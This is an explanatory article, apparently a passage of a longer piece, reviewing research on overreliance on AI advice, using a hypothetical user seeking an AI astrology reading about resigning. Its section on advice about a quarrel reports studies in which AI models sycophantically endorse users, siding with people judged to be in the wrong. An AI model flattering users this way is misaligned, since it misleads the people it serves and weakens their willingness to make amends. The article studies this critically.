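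The user might have made some of the same mistakes without the advice, so the 90% doesn't show how much damage the advice did. To measure this, people in 20 of the 22 experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The user's 100 cases might then look like this.

| Advice | Her first answer | Cases | Cases where she ends up agreeing with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
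| Right | Wrong | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 |

The advice led her to abandon 12 correct answers and fix 18 mistakes, which raised her total from 65 right answers to 71. The chatbot helped her overall, even though she overrelied on it heavily. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition that counts only the 12 abandoned answers as overreliance, for a rate of 12 out of 15, or 80%. Researchers use both definitions, so rates from different experiments often aren't comparable.

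### Advice with no answer key

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that career and relationship advice has no clear benchmark for a correct answer, so nobody can score advice like "Trust yourself to walk through it" as right or wrong. They propose looking at outcomes instead. By this measure, a user has overrelied if she relies on a model and doesn't get the result she wanted.

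Outcomes across many people are informative, but a single outcome can mislead. If Dana resigns because of a tarot card and then finds a job she loves, the card was still no reason to resign. If she changes jobs on the recommendation of an adviser who has seen her savings and her contract, and her new employer unexpectedly goes bankrupt, she wasn't foolish to listen. In either case, she never finds out what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

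Reliance on advice is best judged by the evidence behind the advice. One test is whether the advice would have changed if the person's circumstances had been different. Suppose a woman consults a card reader about a choice. A shuffled deck would have given her the same card whether she had savings for two weeks or two years. If a reading contains no information relevant to her choice, the best decision is the one she would have made without it, and changing her mind because of the reading is overreliance even if it turns out well. The exception is when two options seem equally good to her, because letting a card decide is then no worse than tossing a coin.

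The test applies to each piece of advice separately. Dana might get two suggestions in one reply, to wait until Jupiter changes sign and to check her notice period, and only the first lacks support.

People often can't apply this test because they don't know what the advice is based on. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) cites research that treats advice from algorithms as a "credence good", something whose quality the buyer can't observe. Buyers then judge it by signs such as fluent language and a confident tone.

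### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

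The models' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether an answer was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it was higher for the correct one about 75 to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People's estimates were higher for the correct one only 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

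On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right more often than they were. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The two models got only 50% and 55% right, and someone used to better answers could reasonably have expected more. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at it.

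In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in the briefest replies. The extra words didn't help them spot errors. Their estimates favoured the correct answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest replies, a difference that could be due to chance.

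These models are old, and current ones would get many more of the questions right. But the effect of length depends more on readers, so it may well persist. An 800-word reading that goes through Dana's chart planet by planet could seem better founded than a single sentence, although both start from the same birth date.

### Attributing intelligence and feelings

Confidence may also depend on what kind of mind people think a chatbot has. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

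Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When it contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%.

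People took ChatGPT's advice more often if they thought it was more intelligent, and slightly less often if they thought it had more subjective experience. Those who believed more strongly that it was conscious reported higher general trust in its advice but didn't follow it more often. Stated trust in ChatGPT on this task had a correlation of 0.58 with taking its advice, which leaves about two thirds of the variation between people unexplained.

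The researchers didn't vary these beliefs, so the links may have other causes. For example, someone who doubts her knowledge of geography might both admire ChatGPT and defer to it. Colombatto and colleagues also note that whether a chatbot seems capable of emotion may matter more when people want advice on relationships or mental health. Dana could discount an emotional-seeming chatbot's answer about the population of Colombia but still listen to its advice about her manager.

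### Following personal advice

The best evidence on personal advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

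Giving the model a participant's survey answers raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing it to make the advice more actionable had no clear effect. People were about eight percentage points less likely to follow advice about careers than about health. But they followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and 62% said they had followed the advice even for the most serious problems.

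The advice didn't improve well-being more than the chats about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Those who act on suggestions may be more ready to make changes. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

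The 75.6% isn't a rate of overreliance, because nobody determined whether the advice was right for each person, and much of it may have been sensible. The researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, so someone advised to exercise might have said yes after a single walk. The control group's high figure suggests that people say yes readily. It is more worrying that the rate didn't clearly drop at higher stakes, because a 20-minute chat provides no more evidence about a large decision than about a small one.

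In a later experiment with real money, people preferred an AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they gave to charity. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers recruited 150 people for each of three groups. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, one group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and the third had no discussion. Participants may already have had firm views about giving. Dana might likewise enjoy a reading about resigning and then do what she already intended to do.

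People also sometimes reject poor advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This tendency may protect users of AI fortune-telling less, because someone who believes in astrology may consider "Saturn is returning" a good reason.

### Advice about a quarrel

Advice can also make people surer of what they already think. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions on average 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

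The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. After eight turns, the endorsed group was about one point more convinced of being in the right, on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or try to improve the situation. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imaginary dispute. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed.

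Nobody knew who was to blame in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel surer. The imaginary disputes are clearer, since they came from forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic. An experiment from the three-week sycophancy project supports this, because people blamed the other party no more after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a neutral one.

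Participants trusted the chatbot that endorsed their views 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. If Dana's chatbot tells her that her manager is jealous of her, the reply may seem impartial to her partly because she agrees with it.

### When the chatbot becomes a companion

With repeated use, someone can also come to need the chatbot itself. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends, partners or listeners. A language model selected posts that teenagers had probably written, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of exams.

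The posts describe comfort, recognition and a place to practise difficult conversations, but also emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people and trouble with schoolwork. Users knew that their companion was artificial but still felt guilt, a sense of obligation towards it, or grief.

The study can't show how common any of this is among teenagers. The researchers searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, so contented users were less likely to appear. They also couldn't verify anyone's age. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model had marked as teenage were marked correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have marked.

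This kind of dependence can develop without bad advice. A teenager could follow none of an AI companion's suggestions and still lose sleep talking to it, or follow one terrible suggestion without being attached to the companion. Measures that help people evaluate advice may therefore do little to reduce attachment.

### Warnings that also discourage good advice

A remedy for overreliance has to make people reject bad advice without rejecting too much good advice. Without a warning, the user with 100 questions accepts 18 of the 20 corrections she needs but also abandons 12 of her 15 vulnerable correct answers. The table compares these results with those under two hypothetical warnings.

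| Warning | Mistakes corrected (of 20) | Correct answers abandoned (of 15) | Right in the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 12 | 71 |
| Halves all her changes of mind | 9 | 6 | 68 |
| Halves only the changes for the worse | 18 | 6 | 77 |

Both warnings reduce her overreliance from 90% to 70% of the cases where the advice is wrong. But the general warning also makes her reject good advice, so she ends up with fewer correct answers than with no warning. If an experiment measured only overreliance, the two warnings would appear equally successful.

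People also sometimes rely on AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. A warning that made these teams more suspicious could easily have lowered their scores.

### Expressed uncertainty and shorter answers

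In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people's confidence in a model's answer fell when it included "I am not sure" and rose when it included "I am sure". To estimate the effect of wording that matched the model's real confidence, the researchers analysed only the cases in which the two happened to agree. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

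Their own answers didn't improve. They could tell the model might be wrong, but didn't know enough to find the right answer themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. This may help explain why Raees and Papangelis include displays of an AI's uncertainty in their list of measures with no effect on appropriate reliance. Dana may be better placed than these participants, because if a chatbot says it can't tell whether she should resign, she can look at her savings or talk to a colleague.

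For a reading, though, it is unclear what the stated uncertainty would refer to. A model may assign a 95% probability to someone born on 14 March having the Sun in Pisces, but have no basis for estimating the probability that a door will open afterwards. Adding "perhaps" to both sentences would hide this difference. It would help more for the model to label which statements came from the date, which from Dana's own words and which were guesses.

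Shorter answers would reduce the confidence that length creates, but the experiments provide no evidence that shorter answers help people spot errors. A less human tone doesn't seem to help either. Cheng and colleagues gave 804 people either warm, informal replies or neutral, machine-like ones, and replies that endorsed the person changed their view of the dispute about equally in both styles.

### Reminders that the system is an AI

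In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from a person and told others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Replies that endorsed them made both groups surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues, which found that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

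Other results point the same way, though less directly. Luettgau and colleagues told all their participants that the advice came from a language model and should be treated with caution, yet three quarters of those who discussed personal matters reported following it. The trial had no group without the warning, so the figure might have been higher without it. The Reddit users who grieved for their companions also knew they had been talking to software.

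This kind of reminder gives the user no reason to doubt one piece of advice more than another. A more specific one, such as "I don't know your savings or your notice period", would show Dana what the advice had left out. Researchers could test whether specific reminders make people reject unfounded advice without ignoring the rest.

### Making people think first

Raees and Papangelis found more encouraging results for "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept a system's advice, for example by giving their own answer first. They also list second opinions among the measures that improved appropriate reliance. Explanations that highlight examples or important features had no effect, and explanations have often increased overreliance. Asking a chatbot to justify a reading could therefore make Dana more confident without making her better informed.

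The evidence behind these conclusions is limited. Only a few experiments tested each measure, and 20 of the 22 mainly used people with no special knowledge of the task. Seven used a simulated AI. Most of the tasks also had right answers, unlike a reading.

A second opinion helps only if it can reveal a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams who saw two AI systems give the same wrong answer abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time, compared with the usual 1.7%. When a team started with a wrong answer and one system agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct advice in 64.5% of cases. People who paste one chatbot's reading of a personal matter into another chatbot run both risks.

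A prompt to consider the opposite is a form of cognitive forcing. It could ask Dana for the best reason to stay in her job before showing her a reading about leaving. The review supports making people think in general, but it doesn't show that this particular question works. It may help in quarrels, because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Asking how the manager sees the dispute would bring that point of view into the conversation.

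Dana can do something similar without any change to the chatbot. Before asking for a reading, she can write down what she would do about her job and what would change her mind. If she then decides to resign and the only new thing is a card, she has good reason to return to her first answer. But if the reply prompts her to check her contract and she finds that she would lose a bonus by leaving in March, that should affect her decision, even though a horoscope led her to check.
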